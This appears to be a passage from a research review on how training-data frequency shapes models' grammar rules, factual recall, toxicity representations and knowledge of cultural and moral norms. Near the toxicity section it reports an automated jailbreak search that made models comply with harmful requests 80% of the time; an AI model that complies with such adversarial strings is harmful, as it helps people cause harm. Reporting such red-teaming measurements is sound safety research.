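The support ratio has so far worked better for comparing versions of one rule than for comparing different rules. Before counting, Li and Sreedhar predicted that models would lose the rules with the lowest ratios in web text. Their chosen counting method gave a ratio of 2.5 for the article rule and 6.9 for the pronoun rule, but the models kept the article rule and lost the pronoun rule. The method missed many cases in web text, and a simpler count of neighbouring words put the pronoun ratio at 0.46, which fits the theory. But the researchers made that count after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Of the 42 predictions they registered in advance, 22 were right, 12 were wrong and 8 could not be scored.

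### Attempts to bring the pronoun rule back

If changing the balance of evidence can make a model lose a rule, changing it back might prevent the loss. Li and Sreedhar tried this by adding sentences with girls' names followed by "she", and boys' names followed by "he", to the web corpus and training new models on the result. They did not try to repair a model that had already lost the rule.

The amounts ranged from 0.01 to 3 times the rate at which TinyStories supports the rule. None of the 12 models recovered the rule while still passing the control test. One ended with 92% on girls' names but no longer did well enough on boys' names to pass the control test. The average margin rose to +0.16 at the TinyStories rate, far below the margins of the models that kept the rule, and fell back to −0.28 at three times that rate.

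The timing of the added sentences didn't explain the failure. The sentences had been spread throughout training, so about a third arrived after the point where the rule normally collapses. The researchers put the full amount into the first 2,400 steps in three further runs, which ended at 17%, 36% and 66%. One had reached 100% while the sentences were still being added, then lost the rule once they stopped. Adding the sentences after the usual point of collapse didn't work either.

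At the TinyStories rate, the added names had a support ratio of 3,565, compared with 7.9 for girls' names in TinyStories itself, so the reason cannot be a shortage of favourable evidence for the added names. A high ratio for some examples of a rule is evidently not enough to make a model apply the rule to others.

Li and Sreedhar conclude that rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore, but their two experiments used different names. To remove the rule, they changed the pronouns that followed the names used in the test. To restore it, they added sentences with other names, so that a model could not pass by memorising them. This left the balance of evidence for "Sue", a test name, unchanged, and the models may have learned to write "she" after the added names without extending this to Sue. A fairer comparison would use the test names in both experiments, or other names in both.

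### Larger models keep the pronoun rule

Only very small models seem to lose the pronoun rule. Li and Sreedhar gave the same test to checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and of an OLMo model with 1 billion. All of them learned the rule early. Performance then fell most in the smallest Pythia model, while models with 410 million parameters or more did not collapse. This fits the idea that a small model has to give up less useful patterns, while a larger one can keep both the general preference for "he" and the exception for girls' names.

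Nobody has repeated the editing experiments on a model larger than 11.5 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the same support ratios would remove a rule from a larger one. Current leading models are thousands of times bigger, and these results give no reason to expect them to lose the rule for which pronoun goes with "Sue". But the size a model needs seems to depend on the task. A model with 410 million parameters was large enough to keep the pronoun rule, while OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare the areas of countries reliably.

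## How frequency shapes a model's internal picture of facts and of toxicity

The small model that stopped writing "she" after girls' names had also mostly stopped carrying information about the name's gender forward to the place where it predicted the pronoun. Li and Sreedhar could detect this only by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Other researchers have used similar measurements to test whether models represent things more clearly when they appear often in the training text. Models do seem to represent frequent facts more clearly, and clearer representations mostly go with better answers. Toxic language involves a trade-off, because training on text full of insults helps a model recognise insults but also teaches it to write them.

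### Directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept has a linear representation if moving further along a single direction in that space corresponds to more of the concept.

Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and its direction for toxicity is (0.6, 0.8). An insult produces the activations (2, 1) and a polite remark produces (−1, 0.5). To score a text, one multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. The insult scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 and the polite remark scores −0.2. A linear probe is a classifier that learns such a direction and a cut-off score from labelled examples. Here any cut-off between −0.2 and 2.0 would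 separate the two texts.

Steering uses the direction to change what the model writes without changing its parameters. Subtracting twice the direction from the insult's activations turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0, and the model then continues as if the text were less toxic. Adding the direction would have the opposite effect.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain some information. The model may not use that information, as BERT's errors with verbs showed. Steering is a stronger test because it measures whether changing the representation changes the output.

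### Linear maps for facts

A fact connects two things, so a single direction is not enough to represent it. Merullo and colleagues instead looked for a linear map, a fixed calculation that turns the activations for a subject into the activations for the right answer. For the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", the map is:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the list of activations for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o is the list at the last layer, from which the model produces "trumpet". W is a grid of numbers and b a list, and both are the same for every musician. If W and b also map Cat Stevens to "guitar", then one simple step closely approximates what the model does in all the layers between.

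To find W, the researchers measured how small changes in s affect o for eight musicians, averaged the results, and scaled up the average because this method gives values that are too small. They did the same for 25 factual relations, including countries and their largest cities, people and their mothers, and stars and their constellations. They dropped one, the continents of landmarks, because the answer was Antarctica 74% of the time.

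They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same answer as the model. To test causality, they run the map backwards to calculate how the activations for Miles Davis would have to change for the model to answer "guitar", make that change, and check whether the model gives that answer. They mostly relied on causality, because a map can easily get a high faithfulness score on a barely trained model that gives the same answer to everything.

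Causality rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject count alone and 0.59 for the answer count alone. The joint count was also the better predictor in the results on trivia questions.

The researchers treated a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfect. On average, relations passed 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together in the pretraining data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most repetition, as the capacity theory of Gu, Lyu and colleagues would predict, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

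The stage of training made little difference. Merullo and colleagues tested eight checkpoints of each OLMo model, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold by the first checkpoint usually had a good map by then, so the total amount of training can't explain the pattern. Common relations might still be simpler for some other reason, and the researchers make no causal claim because testing one would require pretraining new models on altered text.

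A model can also know a fact with far fewer than 1,000 mentions, so these thresholds aren't requirements for recall. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five solved examples. Its causality score for that relation was 44%, so it must have recalled many of these facts in some way that a single linear map does not capture. For most relations, though, accuracy and causality were close by the end of training, differing by 11 points on average.

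The link is strong enough to roughly estimate frequency from a model's internals. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to OLMo-7B's scores, then used it to estimate how often GPT-J's training text mentioned each answer. About 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. That share was 42% when the estimates used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers. Individual estimates could be far off. GPT-J's training text mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the question about Prince Harry's.

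The evidence is weaker for relations that are not plain facts. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42. This is partly because co-occurrences are harder to count for such relations. A text describing a coconut probably does use the words "coconut" and "brown" together, but a text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history". The researchers left other non-factual relations, such as the association between pilots and men, for later work. Norms are even harder to count this way, because no pair of names identifies the passages that teach a model that insults are wrong.

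### What toxicity filters remove

Researchers who study toxicity therefore use a cruder measure: how much of the training text is toxic. Many developers filter out toxic text before pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested how this filtering affects a model, as part of a project that pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each.

They scored documents with Perspective API, a program that rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. They then removed every document above a chosen score and trained a model on the rest. The strictest filter, which removed everything above 0.3, discarded 39% of C4, a public corpus of web pages. An inverse filter discarded the 8% of documents that scored as least toxic.

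Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. The researchers had trained every model on the same labelled examples before the identification tests, so the difference came from pretraining. Having less text can't fully explain this, because the inverse filter also removed text and gave the best identification results on every test set.

Longpre and colleagues measured how much toxic text the models wrote without any further training to prevent it. Their results therefore don't show that a developer must choose between a model that recognises toxic language and one that avoids it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model that has learned more about toxicity is easier to correct afterwards.

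### Crowded features

Their reason for expecting this comes from a theory called superposition. A model has to represent far more features of text than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. Li and colleagues measured the sharing with a quantity they call entanglement. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

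Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Overlap ranges from 0, for two directions at right angles, to 1, for two directions on the same line. Three directions in a flat plane can't all be at right angles. If they are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 30 degrees apart, those two have an entanglement of 0.87, but the third can be almost at right angles to both, which gives it an entanglement of 0.26.

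Steering a model away from one feature also affects the features entangled with it. If the two features 30 degrees apart were toxicity and football, steering one unit away from toxicity would also move the model's internal representation 0.87 units away from football, and the model would get worse at writing about the sport.

To test whether frequency affects entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models on artificial sequences from three sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the models had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions. Even the best arrangement would leave an average entanglement of at least 0.43. One source supplied less data than the other two, and when it supplied very little, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply and approached the average for the other features, about 0.8.

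By analogy, a model trained on carefully filtered text might store toxicity in a way that overlaps with some unrelated, more common concept, and adding toxic text to the training data might separate the two. The analogy is loose because a repeating sequence of symbols is much simpler than toxicity, and a real model has many more than four dimensions.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained language models with the Olmo-1B architecture, which has about a billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and took the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussions. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total, which grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

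Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements, but their general knowledge hardly changed. Models trained on equal amounts of text scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

The researchers then trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, in the models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan text. They used 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity, taken from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model trained on 4chan, but only by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads that were especially good at detecting toxicity. This can matter more than the average for steering, which usually changes only the best heads.

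They also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 of these were toxic words in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. Evidently the clean model already represented toxicity to some degree, and training on the forum posts made that representation more distinct.

That fits a result from a much longer training run. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed the directions for traits such as "evil" through the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens if the run was the full 5.9 trillion, and could still steer the finished assistant. They kept changing in detail for the rest of pretraining.

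### Easier to steer away from toxicity

Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads in each model at three strengths. They gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic endings, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages its general ability.

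| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

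Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. Toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the clean model. The researchers call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size and advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

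The advantage is less consistent between models that have lost a similar amount of general ability. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one give nearly the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). With these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The statements for the probes also came from ToxiGen, and if the steering directions came from the same statements, they would suit that test best.

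The lowest toxicity scores in the table are also the least useful, because they come with a higher loss. At a loss of 3.23, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens, compared with 14 before steering. Perspective API does not penalise incoherent text, so some of the drop in toxicity may come from a drop in quality.

Other methods besides steering also worked better after training on 4chan. The researchers tried a written instruction to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Each entry below gives toxicity on ToxiGen, then on RealToxicityPrompts.

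| Method | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |

Fine-tuning gained little from the toxic text, but DPO gained a lot, and the loss was only 0.02 higher than for the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO did better than weak steering. DPO's gain is arguably the most important result in the study, because developers widely use DPO to turn base models into assistants. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which steering performed poorly next to simple prompting and fine-tuning, so an advantage limited to steering would have mattered less in practice.

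Li and colleagues compared their approach with two earlier methods that keep the toxic text in the corpus, label each passage with its toxicity, and prompt the model for text with a non-toxic label at test time. They brought toxicity down to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, close to the 16.3 of the weakly steered 4chan model, but only to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Another test measured more directly whether the models would help someone do harm. The researchers used a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. With 200 requests, the gap between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be chance. Both models still complied far too often for steering to count as a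 defence.

### Recognising a violation and committing one

With facts, a clear representation and good behaviour usually come together. A model with a good map from countries to their largest cities will normally name the right city, which is what users want. But a clear concept of toxicity can help a model either avoid insults or write better ones, so something else has to determine which it does.

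The 4chan posts gave the models examples of insults, which helped them tell insults from other text. The posts also made the models more likely to write insults, because a model trained to predict the next word learns to produce them in roughly the proportion in which they appear in its training data. Li and Sreedhar's models learned to write "a apple" in much the same way. More frequent violations of a norm can therefore improve a model's knowledge of the norm while making the model less likely to follow it, until later training puts that knowledge to use.

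*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered general performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself was responsible.

Training text that showed violations and also marked them as wrong might separate the two effects. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a corpus along these lines in *Safety Pretraining*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that the pages explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. They also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and inserted a warning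 marker at random points in harmful text. Together with filtering, these changes reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) then varied when this material appeared. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing the rewritten and marked text from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The model that never received it had trained only on safe text, yet it was the least safe of the four base models under ordinary sampling.

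Probes in the final layer separated safe from unsafe text best when the material had been in the training data from the start. The improvement was slight without the warning markers and larger with them, as expected, because the model has to predict where a marker will appear. Under ordinary sampling, however, the base models that behaved most safely had received the material after 20% or 60% of training. The models with the clearest internal distinction behaved most safely when the researchers used a search method that acts on this distinction by discarding continuations likely to lead to a warning marker.

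This is the closest thing to a later test of the 4chan result, and there seems to be no exact replication. It supports the idea that removing all harmful text can backfire, but it doesn't support adding raw toxic text, because the harmful pages were rewritten or marked. Models that received the material earlier also received more of it, although Sam and colleagues note that more did not always make a model safer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies text about AI, also describes its results as consistent with the benefits of toxic text, but notes that filtering still has uses.

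Training on unsafe replies paired with critiques may also help an assistant keep what it learns in post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a single source. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way to refuse harmful requests, after which the copies refused about equally often. Subsequent DPO on general preference data lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of them.

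Another copy, trained on normative prose such as specifications of how AI models should behave and surveys of people's values, gained little or no protection. In this experiment, concrete violations with corrections did more than general statements of the norm, but the corrections may not be the reason. The first source is full of harmful requests like those in the test, and no copy trained on the unsafe drafts without the critiques. The safety text also helped only when it came last, and the benefit nearly vanished when the text was only a few ten-thousandths the size of the training data before it.

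### How far the 4chan result might extend

The models in the 4chan experiment were small even for 2025, and they trained on less than 0.5% as much text as Olmo 3. If toxic data helps by reducing crowding, a larger model with more dimensions may benefit less. A corpus of trillions of tokens will also contain a lot of toxic language even if the filters miss only a tiny share of it. But the advantage appeared with several methods of correction, so it is less likely to be an artifact of one technique.

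4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in slang, subject and tone as well as in toxicity, so a model could learn to recognise the forum instead of toxicity. The probe results are some evidence against this, because the ToxiGen statements did not come from 4chan. But a model trained on 25% 4chan text also received about 28% more text than the clean model. The researchers' comparison with equal amounts of text covered only exam questions, so the extra training could account for part of the one-point gain in probe accuracy. Adding the same amount of text from a harmless forum would have tested both possibilities.

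It is also unclear whether models need examples of other undesirable content to learn to avoid it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Probes on these models could still tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. After the same training to refuse medical questions, the 1.8-billion-parameter model whose medical tokens had been replaced with a blank marker refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

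Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from toxicity to the kind of distinction the model has to make. Medical terms are mostly unfamiliar to a model that never trained on them, so it can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text is largely made of ordinary words, so a model has to learn which uses of them are insulting. Their filtered models had similar trouble with finer distinctions within medicine, and were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease.

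By that reasoning, examples should matter most for norms whose violations look like ordinary text. Perspective API measures insults, threats and profanity, which often use distinctive words. A broken promise or a misleading sales pitch may contain no unusual words, so a model might need more examples to recognise it, or examples that explain what is wrong. The 4chan experiment did not cover such norms.

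## Moral norms that are widely and thinly documented

The toxicity experiments measured how much of the training text breaks a norm. Whether a model knows the norm is a separate question, which researchers can study much as they study knowledge of facts. Knowing a norm here means being able to tell what people approve of, whether or not the model acts on it. Novels, news reports and court judgments all make clear that hurting people is wrong. Far fewer texts probably mention that an Indonesian host should put a wrapped present aside instead of opening it in front of the guest. If models learn norms the way they learn facts, they should know the norm against hurting people much better than the one about presents.

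### Broad moral categories in base models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 models, seven of them base models, represent five moral categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people have several distinct moral concerns, not just a concern about harm. For each category, the researchers averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted its average over contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of social convention. They used the resulting direction to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by category.

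In all seven base models, the posts in each of the five categories scored higher than a social-norm baseline. Some of the gaps were small, with averages ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at whichever layer separated the posts best. Post-training strengthened some of the directions and weakened others, but the base models already had all of them, so they must come from pretraining.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, got much weaker results from 23 open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They split each category into a good and a bad side, such as care and harm. They used 251,334 crowd-sourced judgements of everyday actions to estimate how typical each action is of its side. A killing, for example, is a more typical case of harm than a slap. They then averaged a model's activations over each side's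 most typical actions to get a prototype for that side.

The prototypes for care and harm pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models, and those for authority and subversion did so in 21. Only sanctity and degradation pointed in opposing directions in every model. People's ratings of how typical an action was correlated with its closeness to its prototype at 0.37 on average and 0.55 at most. Linear probes explained at most 34% of the variation in these ratings.

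Both results can be true because the studies tested different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether a model represents which moral concern a text is about, while Li, Teng and colleagues tested whether it represents which side of that concern an action is on, and how strongly. Comforting a crying child and mocking one are both about care, so a direction that gave both a high score would do well on the test with Reddit posts but would not separate care from harm. The results for authority fit this explanation, because authority was typically the easiest category to tell from the baseline, yet its good and bad sides overlapped the most.

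Models may be able to distinguish comforting from mocking despite the overlap, because a small difference can reliably separate the two even when their averages are close. The human ratings are also noisy, since each came from a single annotator.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the components that produce moral verdicts. In 14 open models, the attention heads that most affected these verdicts had about as much effect on verdicts about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Removing ten of these heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable actions in a standard set of ethical scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models could still identify which standard a prompt involved 81% to 92% of the time, but many of the internal features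 that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally".

If models judge all kinds of conduct with the same components, text about common norms might also help them apply rare ones, much as a document about one slope calculation helped with other slope calculations. Nobody has tested this. None of these three studies counted how often the training text discusses each category, so it is unknown whether loyalty had the weakest directions because people write about it less.

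### Contested moral questions in 55 countries

Norms that vary between countries can be compared more closely with facts, because some countries appear in training text far more often than others. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested early English models against two surveys. The World Values Survey covered 19 topics, including divorce, bribery and the death penalty, in 55 countries. A 2013 Pew Research Center survey covered eight topics in 40 countries.

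They scored GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the difference in log probability between two opposite endings to a statement about a country, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" after a phrase about getting a divorce there. They averaged this score over five pairs of endings, and also gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how well the results correlated with people's ratings. The ratings by English speakers come from a separate study with 234 participants, about half from North America and Europe.

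| Model | English speakers | World Values Survey, no country in prompt | World Values Survey, country in prompt | Pew, no country in prompt | Pew, country in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3, probabilities | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.66 |

The models predicted the English speakers' ratings much better than the survey answers. Some of this gap comes from the questions, since the English speakers rated statements that nearly everybody accepts, such as that one should not kill people, while the surveys asked about more contested topics. The World Values Survey results also seem to reflect differences between topics more than between countries, because naming the country barely changed them. Naming the country helped much more with the Pew survey. GPT-3 could reproduce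 sentences from that survey's website, so its training text evidently included them, but its answers did not match the published figures.

Predictions were more accurate for rich Western countries than for others. GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people in the other countries found political violence and wife-beating. It also underestimated how acceptable people in rich Western countries found divorce and homosexuality, so its errors did not come only from applying accurate Western views to other countries.

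These results would fit an effect of frequency, but Ramezani and Xu did not measure frequencies in the training text. They could not tell whether the text left out some countries' norms or described them from an outsider's point of view. Outside accounts are a bigger problem for norms than for facts like Dante's birthplace. A thousand American articles about morals in another country might mainly teach a model what Americans believe about that country, and adding more such articles would not correct this.

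Ramezani and Xu fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on survey answers, written as sentences stating what a person in a given country believes, with up to 100 answers for each topic and country. The model's correlation with the survey ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.83 for held-out combinations of topic and country. It reached 0.76 for countries left out entirely but only 0.51 for topics left out entirely, which suggests that the model mostly learned how people everywhere tend to rate each topic. Its correlation with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to about 0.71, though a model with only 117 million parameters may be especially prone to losing accuracy on one set of norms when it learns another.

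A year earlier, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?*, had warned that multilingual models might apply the norms of languages with plenty of training text to languages with little. In each of five languages, their model's judgements correlated at 0.80 or more with the same set of human ratings. This could be because the model applied one language's norms to the others, but the statements it judged were not designed to bring out cultural differences, and it had learned to treat translations as equivalent.

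### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Much newer models still represent differences between societies poorly. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 everyday scenarios were. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in one of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

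The researchers measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. Suppose three societies rate a scenario −2, 0 and 2. A model that estimates −1, 0 and 1 gets the pattern exactly right but makes the differences half their real size. A model that estimates 1, 0 and −1 also makes the differences half their real size, but it puts the societies in reverse order.

The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did. The correlation between estimates and ratings across societies, averaged over the scenarios, was between 0.23 and 0.33. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Models can do much better within a single society. Eriksson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models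 estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants.

Errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between error and a development index. But these societies also tended to have less unusual norms and ratings that varied more from scenario to scenario, and both of these went with smaller errors. When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for them, most of the relationship between development and error disappeared, and sometimes all of it. The correlations may therefore owe little to the amount of training text about each society, for which development is only a rough stand-in.

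The type of behaviour may be more informative. The models told societies apart best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking. They generally did better on behaviours for which more respondents gave vulgarity as the main objection, even after adjusting for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about differences over such behaviours. That would be a frequency effect for particular norms, whatever the country. This is plausible because a travel guide is more likely to warn visitors about kissing in public than about reading a newspaper. But the researchers did not count any texts, and 15 behaviours are too few to settle the matter.

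Some of the errors could also be failures of recall. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning, and reasoning had helped leading models recall obscure facts from Wikipedia. Eriksson and colleagues say their results do not show whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

### Choosing the documented behaviour and recommending it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that models learn some norms without using them. It introduced CultureLens, a set of 9,261 scenarios based on published descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. The scenario about the Indonesian host and the present comes from this set. The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

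When the prompt gave only the country, the models chose the documented behaviour over its opposite in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases. Their free-form advice matched the documented norm in 58.2% to 74.5%. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The two-option scores also overstate country-specific knowledge, since the models chose correctly in 69.9% to 77.8% of cases even when the prompt named no country.

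When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the models' default norms, not from a failure to learn other countries' norms. The remaining gap could reflect thinner coverage in the training text, but Arif and colleagues did not measure that coverage.

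A model can also fail to use knowledge it has learned. When the prompt named the country but misstated its norm, the models chose the documented behaviour only 29% to 44% of the time. Blocking the false statement's influence on the answer inside the two smaller models raised the share of good advice from 18% to 58% in one and from 14% to 67% in the other, about the same as when the prompt contained no false statement.

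### Counting customs and norms

The most detailed study to compare cultural knowledge with training counts is about food and clothing. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B to complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears. They then searched the model's training corpus for documents that link each item to the culture. If "biryani" appears in 1,000 documents and 300 of them link it to India, its score for India is 0.3. They counted an item as memorised for a culture if this score was far above its scores for the other cultures for which the model had named it.

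The model memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. Most of its answers were generic items such as rice or T-shirts. Almost all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones. For less documented cultures, the model also tended to give items from better documented ones, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour.

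These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the definition of a memorised item depends on the training counts. When more documents mention a culture, more of them usually link it to any given dish, so the dish is more likely to count as memorised. The study also measured what the model tends to mention, not whether it would answer a question about the culture correctly.

Other work on cultural terms gives mixed results. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) reports that six models were generally more accurate about popular Bengali terms than obscure ones. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) counted Arab names, foods and places in a large web corpus. When tested in Arabic, models favoured Western alternatives most often over the Arab terms that were most frequent in the corpus. This may be partly because some of the terms have several meanings.

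Searching for pairs of names is not much help in finding passages about norms. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to label 5.6 million items from training sets, tests and real conversations. Cultural facts and customs, moral and social attitudes, and conduct in a particular situation had separate labels. Facts, customs and general cultural references were the largest groups in every dataset. Sahu and colleagues think this probably helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on questions about values or social behaviour.

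Their labels are too rough to measure the coverage of individual norms. On English text, the model's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more. The researchers also did not compare the amount of text about each country or norm with how accurately models answer questions about it.

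Their training experiments suggest that accuracy depends on more than the amount of cultural text. Training a finished assistant further on only the culturally labelled examples raised its accuracy on a test of social acceptability by just 0.2 points. When they trained a base model on a full set of examples, adding the labels to the text raised accuracy on the same test by 8 points, although the cultural content was the same.

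*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) comes closer to tracing moral judgements to their sources by searching OLMo-2 32B's training data for phrases from the model's moral explanations. Different languages matched different parts of the data, and a large share of the matches came from the later stages of training. But those stages contain many step-by-step explanations, so the matches may reflect the style of the answers rather than where the model learned the norms.

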